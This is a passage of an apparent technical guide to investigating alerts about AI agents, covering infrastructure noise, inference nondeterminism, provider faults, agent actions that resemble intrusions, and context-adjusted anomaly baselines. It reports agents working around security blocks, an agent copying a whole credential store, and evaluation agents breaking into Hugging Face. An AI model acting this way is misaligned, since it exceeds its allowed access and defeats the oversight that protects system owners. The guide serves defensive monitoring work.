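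Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran into several such problems when it ran the same benchmark on open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, and some sent empty or cut-off replies even though the model had not reached its token limit. A few replies took longer than ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the limit. When an agent's reply is cut off, it can contain an incomplete tool call, which then fails and adds another step.

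Many agents run their tools in containers, isolated environments with a fixed memory limit. The system kills a container that exceeds its limit, which can stop the session. When the software restarts the session from the beginning, the agent repeats the calls it has already made, so an invoice that normally takes 12 calls may take 24. A tight limit on processor time instead slows the tools until they begin to time out.

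### Slower sessions and changed behaviour

Some of these conditions change only the measurements, while others change what the agent does. Suppose a normal invoice session has 12 tool calls of one second each and 13 model calls of two seconds each, 38 seconds in total. If four of the tool calls take eight seconds each, the session lasts 66 seconds, but the order of the calls, their arguments and the tokens are the same. A latency alert would correctly indicate a slow API but give no reason to suspect the agent.

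Load can also distort the telemetry. Nguyen and colleagues note that sampling and delayed logging can hide short bursts of activity on busy systems. If the invoice company's logging service drops records, the number of tool calls may appear to fall when it has risen.

The agent's behaviour has changed if it calls different tools, changes the arguments, skips a check or stops early. For example, after three timeouts it might take a supplier's bank details from an old e-mail. That session may be shorter than usual and trigger no latency alert, but it is far more dangerous than one that waited a minute for the API. Before closing an alert as a delay, the operator should compare the sequence of actions with the usual one, ignoring exact repeats.

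### Anthropic's infrastructure experiment

The clearest published measurement of hardware limits affecting agents is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

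The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it temporarily. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness (the software that runs the agent) and tasks.

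| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The fall in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was also statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

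Increasing resources to three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. Success hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes would explain less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

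In one task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages. This worked when the memory limit was generous, but under a tight limit the container ran out of memory before the agent had started writing its solution. Other models wrote their own code for the mathematics and needed much less memory. The same limit can therefore make one version of an agent fail and leave another unaffected.

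Anthropic repeated the comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. Its other models were affected in the same direction, but it did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API was slower at busy times, but it did not measure this.

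These results come from evaluations with fixed tasks and known answers. The evaluations measured success rather than false alarms, and varied the container's limits rather than traffic, queues or packet loss. The mechanism also applies in deployment, since a memory limit can kill a working session or block one way of completing a task, but the 6-point figure does not. An invoice agent that mostly calls APIs will probably be less affected by the limits than an agent that compiles software. The company can measure its own agent's sensitivity by running the same test invoices under different limits.

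### How server load changes the model's output

Server load can change an agent's choices even when every request succeeds on time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its temperature setting controls how much chance affects which one it picks. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers.

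Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The programs that run on the server's graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. This slightly changes the probabilities, and when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable.

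The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the programs with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

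Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found the same effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format and temperature zero, one small reasoning model's answers to competition mathematics problems varied in length across the combinations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The figure was 211 tokens for a model of similar size that does not write out long reasoning. A 32-bit format removed the variation on these problems.

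Yuan and colleagues also blame the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, saying that the calculations used to run a language model rarely depend on that order and give identical results when the whole batch is identical. Its experiment supports this, since fixing the order of addition was enough to remove the variation. The dispute matters little to the operator, because in both accounts the output depends on conditions that only the provider can see. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that programs that fix the order of addition can still give different results on different types of GPU.

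Batch size may well explain why the operator cannot reproduce an invoice session, but it is a poor explanation for a doubled daily average, because there is no obvious reason why rounding differences would push 100,000 sessions in the same direction. Neither group tested whether busier servers make agents take more steps.

### Faults at the model provider

A provider's faults can change an agent's behaviour in ways its customers cannot see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company attributes the problems entirely to bugs and states that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

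The first bug began on 5 August. It sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and this increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, they made up 16% of the total. The additional bad answers therefore came from a change in how Anthropic managed load, not from load itself.

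The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. If each of the 13 model calls in an invoice session had an independent 16% chance of misdirection, about 90% of sessions would contain at least one misdirected call. With sticky routing, far fewer sessions would be affected, but most of the calls in those sessions would be misdirected. An operator might mistake this pattern for an attack on selected invoices.

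The other two bugs came from updates on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. The other could exclude the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug began. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The symptoms also differed between platforms. On Amazon's service, misdirected requests peaked at only 0.18%. Because faults can go undiagnosed for weeks, a status page with no reported problems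 is weak evidence that the provider is working normally.

Testing the model directly may not settle the question either. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three later changes degraded its coding agent and its toolkit for building agents, but not the API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes reached different groups of users at different times in March and April 2026. A test prompt sent straight to the API would have given normal results throughout that period, so the invoice company should send its test invoices through the complete agent.

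### How much variation needs no external cause

Agents' results vary a great deal even when conditions stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on 500 software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times. Between runs of the same combination, the share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

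Results on individual tasks varied much more. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the problems on some attempts but not on others.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

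The study does not separate the effects of sampling from those of the servers. At normal temperatures, random sampling alone can make two runs diverge. At temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues point to rounding, batching and hardware as causes of the variation. These causes are external, but they would not appear in the operator's records of load or packet loss.

Business tasks show similar variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office software and restores the software to the same state before each run, yet one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a 1.34-fold spread in token use when an agent repeats the same coding task. Reducing the full instructions to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so a change in how staff write their requests could look like a fault in the agent. Bai and colleagues found that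 the more expensive runs of a task contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Some repetition is therefore normal, and a few identical look-ups in one invoice session do not prove that anything outside the agent went wrong.

The number of affected sessions shows whether chance is a plausible explanation. Suppose the number of tool calls per invoice has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation as large as 12. If sessions are independent, the standard deviation of an average over *n* sessions is

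$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A single session with 24 calls is unremarkable, at only one standard deviation above the mean, but an average of 24 over 25 sessions is five standard deviations above it. Chance cannot explain a doubled average over a whole day of 100,000 sessions. Many of those sessions must share a cause, which may not be harmless.

### A checklist for the invoice agent

On the morning the tool calls doubled, the company should first hold payments from the affected sessions, since a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong payment. It should then check whether the increase is spread across many sessions or comes from a few extreme ones. The checks below start with the reading that distinguishes between the most explanations and end with the slowest test.

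| Order | What to look at | Result that supports the explanation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply before each repeated call | Slow API or network: the earlier request timed out | The earlier request succeeded, which suggests a loop, or the extra calls are not repeats |
| 2 | The supplier API's response time, minute by minute | Load: it rose before the tool calls did | It stayed flat, or rose only after the tool calls did |
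| 3 | Sessions that did not use the slow API | Slow API: they still need about 12 calls | They doubled as well |
| 4 | Packet loss and round-trip time for each destination | Network: several destinations on one link got worse, and large transfers failed first | Loss is normal and only one supplier is slow |
| 5 | Refusals and delays from the model provider | Rate limit: sessions waited or failed after refusals | There were no refusals, or the agent's extra calls used up the quota |
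| 6 | Killed containers and restarts | Memory limit: the extra calls repeat earlier steps after a restart | No container restarted |
| 7 | Several runs of stored test invoices through the complete agent | Provider fault: results differ from earlier runs by more than the usual variation, with the agent's version unchanged | Results match earlier runs, although a fault that affects few requests could still escape |
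| 8 | The same test invoices with an artificial delay in a copy of the API | Load: calls roughly double when only the delay changes | Calls stay near 12 |

The second reading needs care because cause and effect can run in either direction. A runaway loop in the invoice agent sends the supplier thousands of extra requests, which can slow the API and cause timeouts. If the tool calls rose at 9:35 and the API slowed at 9:40, the agent may have caused the load that seems to explain its behaviour. The clocks on both systems must be synchronised closely enough to show which came first.

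Suppose instead that the API slowed at 9:40 and the tool calls rose at 9:42. Eleven of the 12 extra calls per invoice repeat a request that timed out, and invoices that do not use this API still need about 12 calls. The slow API then explains almost all of the increase, and the agent can keep running while the company contacts the supplier. The operator still has to check the remaining extra call. If it fetched an unrelated supplier's records in some sessions, the slow API does not explain that, and payments from those sessions should stay on hold.

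## Checking whether other activity or legitimate work explains the alert

An alert can have an innocent explanation even if every server and network link was working normally. Another program or person may have performed the action, or the agent may have needed it for its task. The slow API did not explain why the invoice agent sometimes fetched an unrelated supplier's records. Injected instructions could have caused that call, but so could a second agent using the same account. The invoice agent could also have needed the records because the supplier on the invoice had sold the debt to another company, which the agent must look up before it can pay.

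### Ordinary agent work that looks like an intrusion

Security software on laptops and servers has rules for detecting what intruders typically do after breaking in, such as collecting stored passwords, downloading tools, and making their programs restart after a reboot. Coding agents do many of the same things in ordinary work. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security vendor Sophos, covers one week of the company's Windows data from June 2026. It counts the machines on which a rule blocked an action attempted by a coding agent or a program it had started.

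| Type of rule | Share of blocking hits, by machine |
|---|---|
| Credential access (reading stored passwords and keys) | 56.2% |
| Execution (running code in ways typical of attackers) | 28.8% |
| Running programs with a low reputation | 4.1% |
| All others | 10.9% |

A single rule, which detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved login data, accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. A popular add-on for coding agents decrypts this data so that the agent can operate the browser. Sophos considers its example almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to block it.

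In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the installer for the programming language Python from the official website. It used a built-in Windows utility that attackers often use to fetch malware, and the security software blocked it. The agent tried again a second later with a small change, made several more attempts ten minutes later, and then switched to a different utility, which the software also blocked. Switching methods after being blocked used to be a good sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have stopped after the first failure, but agents routinely do it to finish their tasks.

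Sophos describes this as a first look at the data. The percentages show which rules agents trigger, but not how often or what share of the hits were harmless. Sophos also could not establish the purpose of every action. For example, the agent Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs at start-up, and Sophos could not tell why without the script's contents. The Hacker News points out that the data also come from only one vendor's customers.

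Security teams faced a similar problem before they had agents to monitor. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts. The practitioners distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. They attributed most false positives to benign triggers, though the study collected opinions and did not measure a rate. The distinction matters because a more accurate detector would still flag the Python download, which did happen as the rule describes, so the investigator needs to know why it happened.

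### Actions recorded under the wrong name

Asking an employee "Did you do this?" is one of an investigator's simplest checks, but it is less informative when an AI agent shares the employee's login. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, points out that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to suggest that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now it may only mean that the user's agent did something the user didn't notice.

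Speed can help distinguish an agent from a person. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026), Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the vendor Resemble AI, gives the example of an account that reads 400 e-mails in two minutes at 3 a.m. But speed does not show whether the agent belongs to the employee who uses the account or to an attacker who has stolen the password.

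A monitor can also attribute an action to the wrong agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a coding agent to test a detector for agents that employees install without approval. When one of the test programs started a tool server, the detector attributed the server to the coding agent, which had started the test but had no use for the server. The researchers fixed this by starting each test program through a launcher that exited immediately, which broke the link to the coding agent. Launchers often exit early in normal use too, so an agent may have been involved even if none appears among a program's surviving parents.

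An earlier version of the same detector wrongly flagged a harmless loop of version-control commands as an agent. The loop had inherited a setting containing the address of a language-model service, as any program does when a developer saves the setting for the whole user account.

A program can falsely identify itself as an AI agent or as an ordinary browser. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes data from the vendor Cequence. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a well-known consumer agent, all of them from attackers trying stolen passwords. A genuine agent, disguised as an ordinary desktop browser, was visiting a telecoms company's website. It became noticeable when about 98% of its traffic switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks to switch.

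Security exercises are also often mistaken for attacks, because they are designed to imitate them. According to Red Canary's *Adversary emulation and testing* (2024), about 24% of the threats the company detected in 2023 were customers' own tests. That figure includes only tests that customers confirmed, so the true share was probably higher. The invoice company should give its investigators the schedule of planned tests, including the machines and methods each will use. A test does not explain actions outside that plan, and a real attacker may strike during a test.

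The organisation that receives the alert may not know that a test exists. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous agents had broken into part of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets. Hugging Face staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to the police, but did not know which language model the agents used. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had been taking part in an OpenAI evaluation.

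*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why Hugging Face could not have worked this out alone. The victim has a record of what the agent did, and the model provider has a record of the model calls and the account that made them, but nothing links the two. The paper proposes planting a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in text the agent will read. The provider then searches its logs for that string within a short period. This requires the provider's cooperation and does not work for agents whose operators run their own models.

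### Intezer's count of AI-related alerts

Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells automated investigation of security alerts. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers and divided the roughly 73,000 (0.43%) that were related to AI into three groups. The alert counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Intezer's label | Meaning | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
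| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule older than AI agents | 94.1% | about 68,700 |
| Security risk | No compromise, but a genuine exposure | 5.8% | about 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | about 15 |

The precision of these alerts is about 0.02% if only attacks count as true alerts, and almost 6% if security risks count too.

The shares count alerts rather than separate incidents, so one busy customer can have a large effect on them. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged a Windows utility as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, but the activity came from a developer's agent setting up its working environment. The benign share was between 77% and 99% for most of the noisiest detections, but only 37% for one, so an operator who applied the 94.1% figure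 to every detection would dismiss some alerts far too readily.

Intezer assigned the labels itself, and Fishbein describes no independent check of them. Its automated system had rated only 79.8% of the alerts benign, so at least 14.3% of them, or roughly 10,400, were noise that the system had rated suspicious or malicious. The system closed 81.7% of the alerts without showing them to an analyst, so at least 1.9%, or about 1,400, were alerts that it closed despite rating them suspicious or malicious. Only 5.4% went to an analyst.

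The "real attack" label is also less informative than it sounds. None of the confirmed attacks was carried out by an organisation's own agent. Fishbein's examples are mainly fraudulent e-mails that used the names of AI companies to appear genuine. Under the same heading, she describes a coding agent that copied passwords from a computer's memory, apparently while trying to fix a fault. She treats this as a serious risk rather than an attack, so it is unclear which group the alert was counted in.

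The data show no attacks by companies' own agents, which is encouraging, but some could have been mislabelled or missed. If 20 hijacked sessions had been mislabelled as noise, correcting the labels would lower the noise figure by less than 0.03 percentage points but more than double the number of real attacks. Such a mistake is plausible because a hijacked coding agent uses the same tools as one doing legitimate work. An attack that triggered no alert would not appear in the data at all.

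Intezer also benefits from the conclusion that alerts are numerous, fast-growing and mostly harmless, because its product closes alerts automatically. Fishbein reports 685% growth between February and June 2026, but describes it once as growth in AI-related alerts' share of all alerts and once as growth in their number. Intezer was adding customers during this period, which would have raised the number even if existing customers' use of agents had not grown. The Intezer and Sophos data are good evidence that normal agent work triggers many old rules, but weaker evidence for the exact proportion of alerts that are harmless.

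### Why a trusted parent process is not enough

Investigators often look first at the suspicious program's parent process. A case that the security vendor Elastic published in August 2026 shows that it is dangerous to close an alert just because the parent is a well-known coding agent with a valid signature from its maker.

On 23 July, Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with fewer permission prompts than usual. Programs it started logged in to a web page through a tunnel, which gives a private computer a public internet address. They downloaded figures such as advertising spending and opened another tunnel to a service on the Mac. They then installed background jobs, one of which ran every minute, to keep the tunnels open after a restart.

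Elastic left two explanations open. The developer may have built a small business dashboard and asked the agent to make it available from elsewhere, or someone may have been securing lasting access to the machine. The programs looked alarming because they repeated their requests until the login page responded, much as malware contacts its controller, and some status messages were in Russian. Security software had also flagged tunnel and private-network programs on the same Mac in the preceding days. But a script waiting for a web page to start would also repeat its requests, and a Russian-speaking developer might well write messages in Russian.

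Having Claude Code as the parent process makes some explanations less likely, such as malware that arrived separately. It does not distinguish a legitimate session from a hijacked one, because Claude Code would be the parent in both.

Canale and Soulis make a related argument about detectors that look only at behaviour. Let β(*a*) be the observable behaviour of program *a*, excluding names and addresses, and let *f* be a detector that uses nothing else. Then for any two programs *a* and *b*,

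$$\beta(a)=\beta(b)\;\Rightarrow\;f(a)=f(b)$$

Some researchers use the term "behavioural twin" for a harmless program that behaves like an AI agent. They made twins of three synthetic agents by connecting the same scripts to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. Two rules that looked only at behaviour flagged all three twins, while the researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none. The agents were simple and ran on one workstation, so the test shows how such false alarms can arise but provides little evidence about error rates in a real company.

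Identifying the service helps to find unapproved agents, but it would not settle Elastic's case, because a hijacked copy of Claude Code connects to the same model as a legitimate one. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes a similar problem on a social network for agents. A person could privately tell an agent to post anything it might post on its own initiative, and an observer who can't see the prompt can't tell which happened. The invoice company has an advantage over that observer if it has kept its agent's prompts.

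The advice from the two vendors' cases can be reconciled if allowances for known agents cover only routine commands. The Hacker News suggests that some execution rules can make allowances when the parent process is a known agent, but that credential rules should stay strict. Elastic warns against automatically closing alerts about logins, tunnels or permanent background jobs just because a coding agent started them. Its case shows that the allowances should exclude this activity as well as access to credentials.

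### Who acted, on what task, with whose authority, and was it needed?

An investigator can settle many of these cases with four questions.

| Question | Useful records | Insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's own credential, the trace and the process history | "It was Ortiz's account" |
| On what task? | The original request, and everything the agent read before it acted | "It was processing invoices" |
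| With whose authority? | The delegation and its limits, or confirmation from the system's owner | "The account had permission" |
| Was the action needed? | The later step that depended on it, and any narrower alternative | "The task succeeded" |

One example is the invoice agent's call for an unrelated supplier's records. The trace shows that the agent itself made the call while processing an invoice from supplier A. The invoice names company B as the payee because B is said to have bought the debt, so the agent had a reason to look up B.

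It is harder to establish whether the change was authorised. If supplier A told the company about the sale of the debt last month through its usual contact, the agent was following an approved change, and the investigator can close the alert. If the only evidence is the invoice, which may be forged, the payment should stay on hold until A confirms the change through a channel not listed on the invoice. If the agent also opened the records of 40 other suppliers, the sale does not explain why.

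In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an outside attacker may behave much like an internal agent pushing against its limits, and recommends looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. For the invoice agent, a look-up followed by a payment to the approved account is much less worrying than one followed by a change of bank details.

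Investigators should write down their answers as well as their decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a correct decision can leave the next investigator without reliable reasoning to reuse when the same alert returns under slightly different conditions.

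### Benign intent and safe action

The fourth question can reveal a problem even when the first three have good answers. The 5.8% of alerts that Intezer labelled as security risks came from legitimate work that created a real exposure. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token (a code that lets a program use a service) copied every password and key in the Mac's credential store into a temporary file. Another program could have read the file while it existed.

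Elastic describes a narrower action on the same kind of store, in which Claude Code reads its own access token. This is documented, expected behaviour. A rule that reports only "an agent accessed the credential store" does not distinguish between the two cases, and neither does a record of the user's intent.

The investigator therefore needs to judge intent and exposure separately:

| | Little or no exposure | Real exposure |
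|---|---|---|
| Legitimate work | The agent reads the one token it needs: close the alert | The agent copies the whole store: delete the copy, replace the exposed secrets and restrict the agent |
| Attack or hijacked agent | A control blocks the agent's attempt to send out a token: find the source of the instructions | The token has left the company: stop the agent and contain the attack |

The main risk in Intezer's data came from agents set to act without asking the user's permission. This setting does no damage by itself, and developers use it to save time. But if the agent later reads malicious instructions or runs malicious code, the user has no chance to refuse. According to Fishbein, a publicly documented attack exploited this setup. Sessions with this setting were also the largest source of false positives.

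The company can address the setting itself, since investigating every such session as a possible intrusion would waste time and closing them all as harmless would leave the risk in place. According to The Hacker News, administrators can disable the setting centrally in Claude Code. Fishbein recommends running agents in containers or virtual machines with restricted access, which limits the damage they can do and makes their actions easier to distinguish from the user's.

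Chocron and colleagues make the same distinction. They define unintentional harm by what the agent's operator wanted, regardless of how severe the harm was or whether the operator was responsible for it. OpenAI did not mean its evaluation to harm Hugging Face, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace stolen credentials.

The invoice agent could cause a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it copies every supplier's bank details into a shared folder to check one account number, then pays the right supplier the right amount. The investigator can rule out an attack, but the company still has to delete the file, find out who opened it, and give the agent a tool that returns only the account it needs.

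## Adjusting the baseline for context

So far, the operator has used context to investigate alerts that had already fired. A detector can also account for context before raising an alert by using a conditional baseline. If the invoice agent always makes more calls when its tools are slow, the monitor can use a higher baseline at those times and raise an alert only when the agent makes more calls than the slow tools explain.

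### Scoring a metric given its context

Let *x* be a metric, such as tool calls per invoice, and *c* the context in which the agent worked. An ordinary detector scores *x* by p(*x*), its probability across all sessions. A conditional detector uses p(*x* | *c*), its probability in sessions with the same context. When only high values matter, a convenient score is

$$\text{score}=-\log_{10}P(X\ge x\mid c)$$

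A score of 3 means that one ordinary session in 1,000 would reach a value this high under the same conditions.

Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, explain how a detector goes wrong if it ignores context. The probability across all sessions is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid c)\,p(c)\,dc$$

A value that almost never occurs in the present context may be common in another. The average then makes it look normal.

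The invoice agent normally makes 12 tool calls per invoice, about four of them to suppliers' systems. Those four pass through a gateway, a server that the company's other programs also use. When the gateway is busy, some calls time out and the agent repeats them.

| Gateway load | Share of sessions | Mean calls per invoice | Standard deviation | Upper three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 4 | 1 | 7 |
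| High | 10% | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Both pooled | 100% | 4.5 | 1.88 | 10.2 |

The pooled standard deviation includes the spread within each kind of load and the distance between their means:

$$\sigma^2=0.9\,(1^2+0.5^2)+0.1\,(2^2+4.5^2)=3.55$$

If the counts roughly follow a bell curve at each load, the pooled limit flags about 28% of ordinary high-load sessions, or about 2,800 false alarms a day at 100,000 sessions a day. It also misses a normal-load session with nine calls, which is five standard deviations above the mean for that load. Separate limits of 7 calls at normal load and 15 at high load catch that session and reduce false alarms to about 135 a day.

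Separate limits make the monitor miss more faults at busy times. Suppose a fault adds five calls to every session it affects. At high load, the monitor catches 97% of faulty sessions with the pooled limit but only 31% with the separate one, because five extra calls are harder to distinguish from ordinary retries. At normal load, the share caught rises from 12% to 98%. If sessions are equally likely to be faulty at both loads, the overall share caught still rises from 21% to 91%.

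The monitor must determine the load from something other than the call count. If it accepted sessions that passed either limit, a session with nine calls at normal load would pass because it is within the high-load limit. If it required sessions to pass both limits, it would flag 84% of ordinary high-load sessions. Wilkinghoff and colleagues reject both shortcuts for this reason and argue that a detector must first identify which context applies.

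### Separate baselines and regression

The seasonal baseline, with its separate z-score for each hour of the week, is already a simple conditional detector. The same formula works for any context:

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}_c}{s_c}$$

This works well for a few distinct conditions, such as the agent's version or the type of task. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that handles several metrics at once. It groups the data by context and trains a separate isolation forest on the behaviour in each group.

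Load has no natural boundary between normal and high. Wherever the operator draws the line, the limit jumps from 7 to 15 calls at that point. Regression avoids the jump by predicting the metric from the context with a function *f* and scoring the residual, the difference between the actual value and the prediction:

$$z=\frac{x-f(c)}{S}$$

Here *S* is the standard deviation of the residuals. Suppose 40% of the gateway's capacity is in use at normal load and 90% at high load. If *u* is the share in use, *f*(*u*) = 10*u* gives the right mean at both loads and predicts seven calls at 70%.

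A single value of *S* is a poor fit, because the calls vary twice as much at high load. In this example *S* would be 1.14, which sets the high-load limit at 12.4 instead of 15 and flags 4.4% of ordinary high-load sessions. The spread therefore has to depend on the context too:

$$z=\frac{x-f(c)}{s(c)}$$

With *s*(*u*) = 0.2 + 2*u*, the limits are again 7 and 15, and the limit at 70% load is 11.8. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to estimate the spread, in which a second regression predicts the absolute values of the first regression's residuals. The statistician Douglas Altman published this method in 1993.

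A straight line is only an approximation here. Timeouts rise sharply as a server approaches its capacity, so the operator should check the fit especially at high load. A curve or a set of decision trees may fit better.

Regression can also include time. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing each metric from a serverless system into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a residual, and scoring only the residual. They would add context such as the event that triggered a program and the program's role. In their example, a surge is normal for a city's traffic-counting program at 8 a.m. but suspicious at midnight.

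### Conditional quantiles

Tokens and latency have long tails, so a limit based on the standard deviation can flag far too many ordinary sessions even after adjusting for context. A conditional quantile sets the limit directly. It is the value that a chosen share τ of ordinary sessions does not exceed in a given context:

$$q_\tau(c)=\min\{x:\;P(X\le x\mid c)\ge\tau\}$$

With τ = 0.999, the monitor flags about one ordinary session in 1,000 at every load, whatever the shape of the distribution. To learn *q*, a model minimises the average of the following loss over past sessions, where *r* is the actual value minus the predicted quantile:

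$$\rho_\tau(r)=\max\big(\tau r,\;(\tau-1)r\big)$$

At τ = 0.999, the loss function penalises a prediction that is too low 999 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The model therefore learns to predict a level that only 0.1% of sessions exceed.

The QCAD method uses decision trees to estimate many quantiles for each context, then scores a value by where it falls among them. It can find values that are unusually low as well as unusually high, but it needs a lot of data. A day of 10,000 high-load sessions has only about ten above the 99.9% quantile, and a context with 200 past sessions probably has none. The operator can use a lower quantile, such as 99%, in contexts with few sessions, but this causes more false alarms.

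### Comparing an agent with its peers

Some conditions are hard to measure, such as a model provider's internal faults. The operator can still allow for them by comparing each agent with others that work under the same conditions at the same time. For agent *i* at time *t*, the robust z-score becomes

$$M_{i,t}=\frac{0.6745\,\big(x_{i,t}-\text{median}_t\big)}{\text{MAD}_t}$$

where the median and the MAD come from the other agents' values at that time. Suppose the company runs 20 copies of the invoice agent. On a bad morning, 19 of them average between eight and ten supplier calls per invoice and one averages 17. The slow morning explains the rise to nine calls, and the remaining eight need another explanation. The operator does not have to know why the morning was slow.

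Calikus and colleagues give an example from heating systems, where a broken valve lets too much hot water through the pipes. A high flow is normal in a building that uses a lot of heat, so a fault shows up as a flow much higher than in other buildings with similar heat use.

The peers have to be comparable, so a copy that handles only 300-line invoices needs its own group. Peer comparison also cannot detect a fault that all the copies share. If a new version makes every copy skip the bank-details check, the median moves with them and no copy stands out. Injected instructions can have the same effect if they arrive in a template that many suppliers use, so the company still needs to compare the copies with their past behaviour.

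### Separating a release from everything else

A release often coincides with other changes. To separate them, the operator can leave some agents on the old version and use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

$$\hat{\delta}=(\bar{x}_{\text{new, after}}-\bar{x}_{\text{new, before}})-(\bar{x}_{\text{old, after}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old, before}})$$

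Suppose the invoice company gives version 41 to the agents that serve half of its suppliers, just as month-end begins. The table shows total tool calls per invoice.

| Agents | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to version 41 | 12.0 | 17.5 | +5.5 |
| Stayed on version 40 | 12.2 | 15.7 | +3.5 |

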